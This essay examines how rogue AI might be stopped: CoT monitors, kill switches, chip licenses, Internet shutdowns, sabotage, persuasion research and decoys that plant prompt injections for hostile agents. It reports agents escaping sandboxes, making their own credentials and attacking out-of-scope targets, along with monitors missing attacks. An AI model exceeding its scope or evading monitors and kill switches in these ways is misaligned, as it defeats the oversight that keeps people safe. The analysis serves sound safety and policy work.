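OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes an AI monitor that reads the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

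Under this rule, an agent no longer keeps running just because nobody is sure what it is doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But staff could still misjudge an alert within those 30 minutes, as they did the suspicious activity in June. An automatic shutdown would avoid that mistake, but it would also interrupt harmless work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

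The monitor can also miss an attack. Anthropic tried its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. The monitoring missed 20 of them all ten times and caught only eight every time. The results come from a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, so newer monitors may do better, but an off switch that relied on that one would often have failed to trigger.

Companies can also buy a kill switch. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, has developed one that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the company knows about, because the agent can't make a service accept a blocked password. It is less plausible for an agent that has made its own credentials, as the agents in July did.

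A company that builds a kill switch for its own computers gains no ability to shut down or attack anyone else's. An attacker might still want to steal the switch to halt the company's work.

### An operating license for chips

An operator may be unable or unwilling to stop its AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, has proposed a way for somebody else to do it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes an "operating license" for the specialized chips in AI data centers. It would work as follows:

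1. Each chip contains a security module, a protected component that controls whether the rest of the chip can run.
2. The module checks that the chip's basic software is genuine and up to date.
3. It also checks for a valid license key, which the manufacturer or a regulator has to renew periodically.
4. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

The authority that issues the keys can stop a chip by not renewing its key, without sending a command or finding a vulnerability. A rogue AI couldn't escape by disconnecting its computers from the Internet, because they would miss the next renewal. But the authority has to know which chips the rogue AI is using, or it would have to refuse renewals to innocent users too.

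How quickly this works depends on how long the licenses last. If they last 30 days and equal numbers expire each day, about 77 percent of the chips are still running a week after the authority stops all renewals. If they last one day, every chip stops within a day, which might be fast enough against a rogue AI that doubles daily. But a day-long failure at the licensing authority would also stop every chip in the system, including those that hospitals rely on.

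CNAS would apply the license mainly to data center chips, so a rogue AI that had moved to home computers or older chips could keep running. Current AI chips already have some of the necessary parts, but CNAS says manufacturers would have to strengthen them against well-resourced attackers who could physically tamper with the chip. It estimated that this would take leading companies between 18 months and four years.

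The license would also be a weapon against a rival. The first use CNAS suggests is enforcing export controls, by limiting what unauthorized buyers can do with American chips. An American regulator that could stop a rogue AI in a Shanghai data center could just as easily stop a Chinese company's ordinary work there. The regulator could disable a target against its owner's will without entering a computer or writing an exploit. The buyer might have accepted the license as a condition of sale, but probably not with a trade dispute or a war in mind.

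Several governments could share the authority. If each renewal required signatures from all five members of a group, any member could shut a chip down by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, all five would have to refuse. In general, if a renewal takes *k* signatures from *n* governments, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals shut the chip down. Requiring three signatures out of five would prevent one government from disabling a rival's chips alone, but a rogue AI could keep running as long as three governments kept signing.

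Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss a related design where a processor attached to an AI chip produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. They think its main advantages are in agreements between countries. A government could use such claims to reassure a rival about its own AI projects without necessarily giving the rival an off switch.

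### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, opposes remote kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single failure can bring down a system. A kill switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who gained control of it could disable chips everywhere, including those in medical scanners and air traffic radar systems.

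Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It gave the government a way to read what users had encrypted, and researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. Reber also compares a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but the objection is serious. It is even stronger when the opponent is a rogue AI, which might take over the licensing authority and switch off the defenders' computers.

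Suspicion of a switch has already caused trouble between countries. China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a backdoor, according to PC Gamer. Nvidia said they did not. This supports the claim that a defensive power can threaten others, since Chinese officials worried about a switch that no one has shown to exist.

Supporters of chip controls reply that a license doesn't have to be secret. CNAS had already argued that its design didn't require hidden monitoring or insecure backdoors, and that the security module could make users install fixes when flaws were found. A later CNAS paper (2024) accepts that some controls are undesirable, but cites the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones and laptops as a good one. It lets only legitimate system software run, which helps deter theft.

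This reply works better against the complaint about secret backdoors than against the complaint about a single point of failure. Even if every customer knows about the license, someone could steal the authority's keys, or the authority could misuse them. Also, unlike a license that a foreign government can refuse to renew, the Secure Enclave mostly protects the person who bought the phone.

The US Congress has debated a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make sellers of advanced AI chips check that chips sent abroad have not ended up in forbidden countries. When lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, it left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The bill's supporters deny that it requires them. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act*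 that it doesn't want kill switches either, and quotes a clause under which the bill may not be read as requiring one. The group calls this a prohibition, but the quoted words only mean that the bill doesn't require a kill switch, so a manufacturer could apparently still install one.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department choose among methods including periodic inspections and signals that reveal a chip's location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the first requirements might not take effect until a year after the bill became law, and that stronger ones might not take effect until about four years after. In March, the chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman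 Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package. Congress has not yet passed the package. Nvidia has separately announced that it will require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips for US government audits.

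The United States is close to requiring chip tracking, but not an operating license. Tracking can't stop a rogue AI, though it could help defenders find the data centers where one might be running. An attacker choosing which data centers to hit would want the same information.

### Shutting down the Internet

Neither tracking nor licensing would help against a rogue AI that was already spreading across computers worldwide. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the Internet so that such an AI couldn't copy itself further or coordinate its copies.

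The first exploits the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the Internet would become unreachable. Many of these networks are outside the United States, so the American government would need foreign companies to cooperate or would have to take control of their systems. Vermeer also considers compromising the cryptographic keys that some networks use to check announcements, a method an ordinary attacker would use.

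Another target is the domain name system, which converts web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organizations operate its 13 root servers, the top level of the system. Nine are based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks shutting the system down may be easier. But many other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numbers directly.

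The third way is to disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, but a few carry far more traffic than the rest. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most Internet traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work, and a rogue AI might be able to use them.

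If the operators of all these systems agreed, they could carry out much of a shutdown with the access they already have. A government acting alone would have to coerce the operators, hack their systems or physically attack their equipment. Either way, the shutdown would do much the same harm to everyone else. Seizing a botnet's server affects only infected computers, but an Internet shutdown would also interrupt banking, traffic control and public safety systems.

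### Nuclear pulses from space

The most destructive option Vermeer examines is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated in space produces a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires on the ground and can destroy the electronics attached to them. A country with nuclear weapons could try this without anyone's cooperation.

It would need a lot of weapons. Vermeer assumes that one detonation produces a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land. To cover a tenth of it, the number of detonations would be:

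0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

Covering all the land would take 1,500 detonations. A single detonation can reach more than a million square kilometers, which would reduce the 150 to about 15. But over most of that area, the pulse would have less than half its peak strength. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how much.

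Even the full number might not work. The pulse can reach 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, to 5,000 volts per meter, and large data centers may have similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody could reliably predict the damage without setting off a real pulse. The attack might harm the electricity grid more than the data centers, and people would need the grid to recover and to fight whatever was left of the AI.

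Vermeer warns that, without communication between governments and a credible signal of intent, the operation would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". He says countries with nuclear weapons, even America's partners, might respond with their own. Their mistake would be understandable, because the operation would use the same weapons and cause the same damage as a real attack, and only the motive would differ.

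If people know where the rogue AI is running, Vermeer suggests cutting the power to just those data centers or that region instead, which would do far less damage. In the defender's own country, it might take only an order to the electricity company. In a country that refused to help, the defender would have to hack the power plant or bomb it.

### Sabotage between states

Some writers want governments to be ready to sabotage rivals' AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss how countries might keep each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that any country seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this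 situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war.

The sabotage could escalate in stages. A government might begin by spying on a rival's AI developers, then secretly corrupt their training runs or make their chips fail more often. After that it might openly attack data centers or power plants, first with hacking and then with physical weapons. The most extreme steps would be attacking many data centers and threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and want governments to improve their cyberattacks so they can avoid physical ones.

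A country that builds a powerful AI endangers its rivals if it loses control of the AI, and also if it keeps control, because it could use the AI against them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to disable the project by the same methods in both cases. This strongly supports the claim that defense and attack need the same tools, since the saboteur doesn't have to know whether the AI is out of control.

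Sabotage could start a war, since the country attacked might retaliate or mistake a limited operation for the beginning of a larger one. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that governments can manage this risk, as nuclear powers learned to do. They propose that governments make the stages of escalation clear in advance so that nobody misreads an attack, build large data centers far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. An AI inspector might eventually report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

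Inspections would help most, because they could remove the reason for an attack. Clear stages of escalation would help with open attacks but less with secret ones. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A government whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may also blame a rival that did nothing.

The plan also depends on data centers remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings not to fortify them, and cite the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. A country that buried its data centers might only want to protect them, but its rivals would lose their means of stopping it. Germany's eastern neighbors had the same reason to worry when it fortified its western border.

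Sabotage is also better at preventing a rogue AI than at removing one, because an attack on a data center would not affect any copies elsewhere.

### Where the overlap begins

Defense and attack start to overlap when someone other than the owner can switch the computers off. An operator that pauses its own agents gains no power over a rival. But a licensing authority that can shut down other people's computers can be as threatening to them as an attacker, even if nobody on its staff knows how to hack.

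A defender has to use the same cyberattacks or weapons as an aggressor when the owner refuses to shut the computers down and the defender can't withhold a license or have the electricity company cut the power. Governments could avoid some of these cases by agreeing beforehand that each will shut down a rogue AI on its own territory when another asks, but the agreement would have to hold even when that AI was the country's most valuable one.

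## Is persuasion used against a rogue AI different from manipulation?

A defender doesn't have to break into a data center or cut its power if it can convince the owner to switch off the machines. It may also have to convince officials to act, and warn members of the public whom the rogue AI is deceiving or recruiting. It could also try to influence the rogue AI itself, because what an agent reads affects what it does next. An attacker would want to influence people and AI agents too.

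*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and lets the person weigh it. If a defender falsely reports a gas leak so that a technician will cut the power to a server room, the lie might save lives, but it is still manipulation by this definition, which depends on the persuader's method. The prohibition in the European Union's AI Act depends mostly on results. It covers manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it might allow the lie about the gas leak.

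### What officials thought they would need to say

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants first had to advise the president without knowing who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

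Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and might require the United States to mobilize around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought doing both would be very difficult, and all four groups wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. American officials might have to use it to convince China that the AI wasn't an American weapon, while the AI could gain time by persuading each government to blame the other.

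Two of the groups wanted a plan for talking to the public, but they couldn't agree on what to ask people to do. Some participants thought civilians might help by destroying machines the AI could take over. Others warned that vigilantes might damage systems the country needed to end the crisis. Telling the truth wouldn't settle this disagreement, because even an accurate warning could lead people to destroy the wrong machines.

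One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate channel that people could trust. Otherwise, the public might not be able to tell real instructions from forged ones.

The exercises show what informed people would want in a crisis, but RAND didn't test whether any message would work. The best evidence on that comes from experiments in which AI models tried to change people's minds.

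### Does honesty make a persuader weaker?

If lies are more persuasive than the truth, an honest defender will be at a disadvantage against a rogue AI that lies. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 American adults in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

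The first three experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points | 5.9% |

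In the first two experiments, the model was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Costello and other researchers had already found in 2024 that short conversations with AI could reduce belief in conspiracy theories, so the new finding was that such conversations could also increase it.

In the third experiment, telling the model to be truthful cut the effect of promoting the theories by about two-thirds but made no detectable difference to debunking. The effect fell partly because the model didn't try to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In these, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than it had been without the instruction.

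The instruction didn't remove the effect completely, because true statements can also mislead. A model can mention a real government secret, leave out the context and let the listener draw a false conclusion. Checking each claim separately won't catch this.

Lying may also add less persuasive power than we might expect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who discussed political issues with AI models. Models told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

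Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims.

We can roughly estimate how much persuasion such a model would lose by being honest. It made about 25 claims per conversation, and across the experiments each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Removing the 38 percent that were inaccurate, or 9 to 10 claims, might therefore reduce its persuasion by almost 3 points. If it could replace them with true claims, it might be just as persuasive as before.

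So a defender should give up little by being honest when it has plenty of facts on its side, but it may not have them in the first days of a rogue AI incident. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments run in similar conditions, within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation with an AI model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by about 7 points more than a conversation about something else. It also worked better than a list of the known facts.

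Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and in that experiment the model relied less on evidence than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. A defender could do the same without overstating what it knows.

### From opinions to actions

Convincing an operator that a machine is dangerous helps only if the operator then shuts it down. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether persuasion changes behavior by giving people a £1 bonus and asking them to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who talked to an AI model gave about 21 pence more on average than those who had an unrelated conversation. Professional fundraisers raised donations by only about 7 pence. The researchers had told the model to give concrete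 facts about what donations achieve, so this is some evidence that informative persuasion can change behavior. But giving away part of a pound is much easier than shutting down an employer's servers on a stranger's advice.

The effects of these conversations fade. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect on political opinions remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The fading matters little if a defender needs someone to pull a plug within the hour, but it matters more if a government has to keep people patient through weeks of network shutdowns, or if a rogue AI is trying to build a lasting group of supporters.

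### Can people tell whom to trust?

People in these experiments were bad at noticing when an AI model misled them. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly listeners felt it had lied or made things up. In the conspiracy experiments, participants trusted AI slightly more after it promoted a theory than after it debunked one.

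Experience helps people judge an AI's advice only if they find out whether the advice was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed science, logic and probability questions with AI assistants. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the accurate assistants 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate ones 21 percent. Without this feedback, the inaccurate assistants persuaded participants 48 percent of the time and the accurate ones 38 percent. An operator who receives an urgent request to shut down a server also lacks feedback, because he has to decide before he can learn whether the request was justified.

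Another possible safeguard is to require AI persuaders to disclose that they are AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. An honest defender can therefore disclose that it is an AI without losing much persuasive power, but disclosure won't do much to protect people from a dishonest persuader. A label also doesn't prove who controls the AI, so a verified message from a known authority would be more useful to an operator.

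Corrections look more promising. In the first conspiracy experiment, some participants heard arguments for a conspiracy theory. Afterward, an AI model told them they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. But they heard the correction immediately, from researchers who admitted the deception. A rogue AI would have no reason to allow an immediate correction, and its victims might not hear from a defender for weeks.

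People may also be more willing to pass on a defender's message than an attacker's. In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about a theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Debunking changed what people were willing to post much more than promotion did, although the two had changed private beliefs by similar amounts when the models followed their instructions.

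### Planting text for a hostile AI to read

AI agents can also be easy to mislead. An agent that reads a web page or a file may follow instructions hidden there as if they came from its user. Attackers use this weakness, known as prompt injection, to hijack helpful assistants, and a defender can use it to disrupt a hostile agent.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that attracts AI attackers to fake services and plants instructions in the replies. It succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against agents using leading models of that year. In its passive mode, Mantis keeps the attacker busy with pointless work. In its active mode, it tricks the agent into giving the defender control of the attacker's computer.

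Fixed traps like these work less well against newer models. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds on agents using six recent models, and on average the traps affected less than 20 percent of the agents' steps. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions. This training protects ordinary users, whose assistants read untrusted web pages and emails, but it also protects a rogue AI based on the same model from the defender. Leaving models vulnerable to planted instructions would be worse, since a rogue AI could then plant them for the defender's own AI to read.

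Newer defenses rely less on giving the agent orders and more on deceiving it about its surroundings. AgentSnare generates fake files and services as the attacker explores. Wang and colleagues tested it against four attacking models on 15 web applications, and none of the models broke into a real target in three attempts. About 90 percent of the attackers' reports of success relied on fake evidence.

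*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that uses fake pages and passwords to identify an attacker, then redirects everything the attacker does to an isolated copy of the application. This reduced break-ins by Claude Opus 4.8 from 26 of 40 applications to 5. Break-ins by ARTEX, a hacking tool that criminals and spies have used, fell from 20 of 40 to none, although nine of the defended runs were invalid. ARTEX also failed on 20 applications that the researchers hadn't used when designing the defense. In about half of ARTEX's defended runs, its exploit worked, but only on the copy.

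These results are impressive for a defender that never has to leave its own computers. But agents can learn to recognize decoys. According to Pasquini and colleagues, one attacking agent identified 97 percent of a set of decoys when its instructions described the warning signs, and 19 percent when they didn't. *Optional Traps* (2026) adds that few studies compare deception with an equally well-secured system without decoys, so it's hard to know how much the deception itself contributes. Decoys also can't stop a rogue AI that is running quietly on someone else's server and never encounters them.

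Decoys can help with attribution, which worried RAND's participants. Pasquini and colleagues built fake services that an agent can use only by writing text or filling in forms. They used the results to identify which of 15 models was behind an attack, and were right about 90 percent of the time. Identifying the model could help a government find the company that made it, but wouldn't show whether someone had launched the attack on purpose.

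### How far rules about content can go

Requiring persuasion to be truthful separates defensive from offensive uses fairly well when the audience is human, because it hinders people spreading falsehoods much more than people correcting them. A comparable rule for hacking is hard to find, because an exploit works equally well for either side and guardrails often can't distinguish attackers from defenders. The closest equivalent is probably working through a botnet's own control channel, which reaches only infected machines.

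The rule still leaves room for abuse. An aggressor could persuade a rival's engineers to shut down a safe AI by telling them only about its real but minor faults. The rule also works only if developers build it into their models. When Costello and colleagues told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused, and belief in the theories fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. A rogue AI might ignore the rule, and someone who stole a defender AI could try to train it out. Truthfulness therefore limits only what people can do with a defender that is working properly.

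Truthfulness doesn't help us judge what a defender does to a hostile AI, because every decoy is deceptive. It is better to judge the deception by where it takes effect. Fake files on the defender's own server pass Jervis's test for a defensive weapon because they affect only intruders who access them. Mantis's active mode fails the test because it takes control of a computer elsewhere, which may not even belong to the attacker. In the Hugging Face attack, such a counterattack might have hit Modal's customer instead of OpenAI.

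## Can an AI be built or licensed to defend but not to attack?

A defender can limit how it uses its abilities, for example by telling only the truth or keeping decoys on its own server. People would have less to worry about if it lacked an attacker's abilities. Developers can try to remove offensive skill from a model, or they can leave it in and restrict who may use it. So far they have mostly restricted access.

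### Taking the skill out

Before training a model, developers can filter malware and exploit code out of the data. After training, they can try to remove dangerous skills the model has learned. One method, known as unlearning, is to train the model further until it does badly on dangerous questions but still does well on others. Another is to alter the patterns of activity inside the model that go with a particular skill. Developers can also leave the skill in place and train the model to refuse requests to use it.

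*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that none of these methods will stop a capable attacker. Filtering removes examples of attacks from the training data, but a model can work out a new attack by reasoning about code, and an agent can look up what it didn't learn. Changes to a model's internal activity often stop working in unfamiliar situations, and they are hard to verify when an agent's behavior develops over many steps. Refusals fail when somebody divides a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Anyone who has the model's files can also train the refusals away cheaply.

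Zhuo and colleagues argue this but didn't test it by training a model on filtered data. Filtering might still be useful if it made a model slower or less reliable at attack. But Claude Mythos Preview supports their main point, since its skill at writing exploits came from general improvements. To filter out the source of that skill, a developer would have to remove a lot of ordinary programming from the training data.

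The nearest thing to a defense-only model so far was Claude Opus 4.6, and that was an accident that ended with Mythos Preview.

### Refusals leave the skill in place

We have better evidence about refusals. In August 2026, OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

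| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the separate filters | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialized model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Sol already had a great deal of offensive ability before OpenAI trained it further to make GPT-5.6-Cyber, but this table doesn't show it because Sol's refusals concealed it. OpenAI also tested whether models could turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. In the standard version of that test, Sol without the filters did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, even though the extra training was partly meant to make GPT-5.6-Cyber refuse less. That training did improve some skills, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on another exploit benchmark.

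Anthropic drew the same kind of line in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5 to vetted users. According to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*, the two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has key safeguards removed.

Refusals can still be useful if they are hard to get around. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. This is an improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can ban an account after the first few attempts. None of these safeguards helps once an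 attacker has the model's files and can run it on their own hardware.

OpenAI has also tried training models to respect limits on where they use their skills. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a simulated version of the test its agents had been taking, with tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried to get at those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In November the company released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

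This may be more useful than refusals for a defender AI, because the model can write an exploit when it has permission and still leave other computers alone. But OpenAI designed the simulation around one known incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid only that kind of violation. The training also depends on somebody setting the scope correctly. If a government told such a model that every computer in the world was within scope, and the model obeyed, the government would have a hunter/killer AI.

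### Teaching agents to hack

Zhuo and colleagues think that defenders should build offensive AI themselves instead of trying to avoid it, mostly for economic reasons. A sophisticated break-in used to take so much skilled work that attackers saved it for valuable targets, and everyone else could rely on not being worth the effort. An AI agent can try thousands of targets at little extra cost, so an attack can be worthwhile even if it fails against nearly all of them.

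An attack is profitable if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the loot is greater than the cost of trying. Suppose that breaking into a small company is worth $1,000 to a criminal. An expert's attempt that costs $5,000 would lose money even if it were certain to succeed, but attempts by an agent that cost $2 each are profitable if more than one in 500 succeeds.

Defenders therefore need to know which of their systems' many flaws an attacker's agents would really use. Zhuo and colleagues think defenders should find out by attacking their own systems first, with agents as good as the attacker's. They want benchmarks that cover a whole attack, since existing ones leave out important steps. They also want agents trained specifically to hack. In early 2026, most hacking agents were general models that people led through fixed steps with outside tools. Hacking is well suited to training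 because an exploit either succeeds or fails, which gives the agent a clear signal about what to do more of.

To keep these agents from causing harm, they propose the following:

1. Developers measure the offensive skill of each version, and the result determines where it may run and who may have it.
2. The strongest agents work only in audited cyber ranges, which are copies of real systems cut off from the Internet. Logs that reveal tampering record everything the agents do.
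3. The records of successful attacks go into suggested patches and tests, and into training separate agents that only detect attacks, find their causes and repair the damage. Developers release these agents and keep the hackers inside.

The paper came out in February 2026. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of sandboxes where they were supposed to be practicing exploits. A stricter sandbox might have held them, but training agents to break into computers also trains them to escape, so sandboxes have to become more secure as the agents become more capable.

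The plan to release defense-only agents has a different problem, which is that somebody who downloads one could train it to attack. An agent that can trace a crash to its cause in an unfamiliar program can already do much of what is needed to exploit that program. Zhuo and colleagues write that these agents can close the gap between finding a flaw and repairing it "without inheriting the dangerous action space of an attacker". But they reject data filtering because a model can work out attacks that were not in its training data, and that objection applies to their defense-only agents too.

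A small agent that does one narrow job may well stay harmless, but this becomes less likely as it gets more capable. Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping hacking skill in responsible hands is a major challenge, and suggest that technical limits on access may be needed in addition to the model's training.

Suppose the plan works and the released agents can't attack. They could have done most of Hugging Face's work in July. But their knowledge would come from attacks already tried in a range, so if a rogue AI invented a new kind of attack, they might not recognize it until the hackers in the range had reproduced it and the agents' developers had trained a new version.

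Defense-only agents would also have trouble proving that a logic flaw is real, or judging how bad it is, since both can require an exploit. They would have no way into a computer whose owner didn't answer. If a copy of the rogue AI was running there, the agents could help warn the owner or the Internet provider and protect neighboring computers.

### Giving the skill only to defenders

If the skill stays in the model, a developer can still decide who uses it. Under a strategy called differential access, developers give defenders better tools than attackers can get. A developer might release a weak model to everyone and encourage defenders to adopt it. It would offer a stronger model only to vetted users, with fewer restrictions for those it trusts most. It would limit the most dangerous model to a handful of organizations, or run it for them as a service without handing over the model.

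Whoever vets organizations for access has to consider how well each one can protect the tool and how many other people depend on its work. A web browser maker does well on both counts, because it has a large security team and its fixes reach everyone who updates. A water utility may need the help more but be less able to protect the tool.

Developers restrict people because the skills themselves are so hard to divide:

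| Skill | What an attacker does with it | What a defender does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Studies a target | Watches for threats and for weak points at home |
| Writing security software | Makes malware | Automates protection |
| Understanding how intruders hide | Avoids detection | Detects intruders |
| Finding ways into a system | Exploits flaws or deceives staff | Fixes the flaws and changes unsafe settings |

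A developer can't supply a capability for defense without also making it available for attack, but it can check who is asking for it and make them promise to use it only for defense.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. In June the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also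 got access.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

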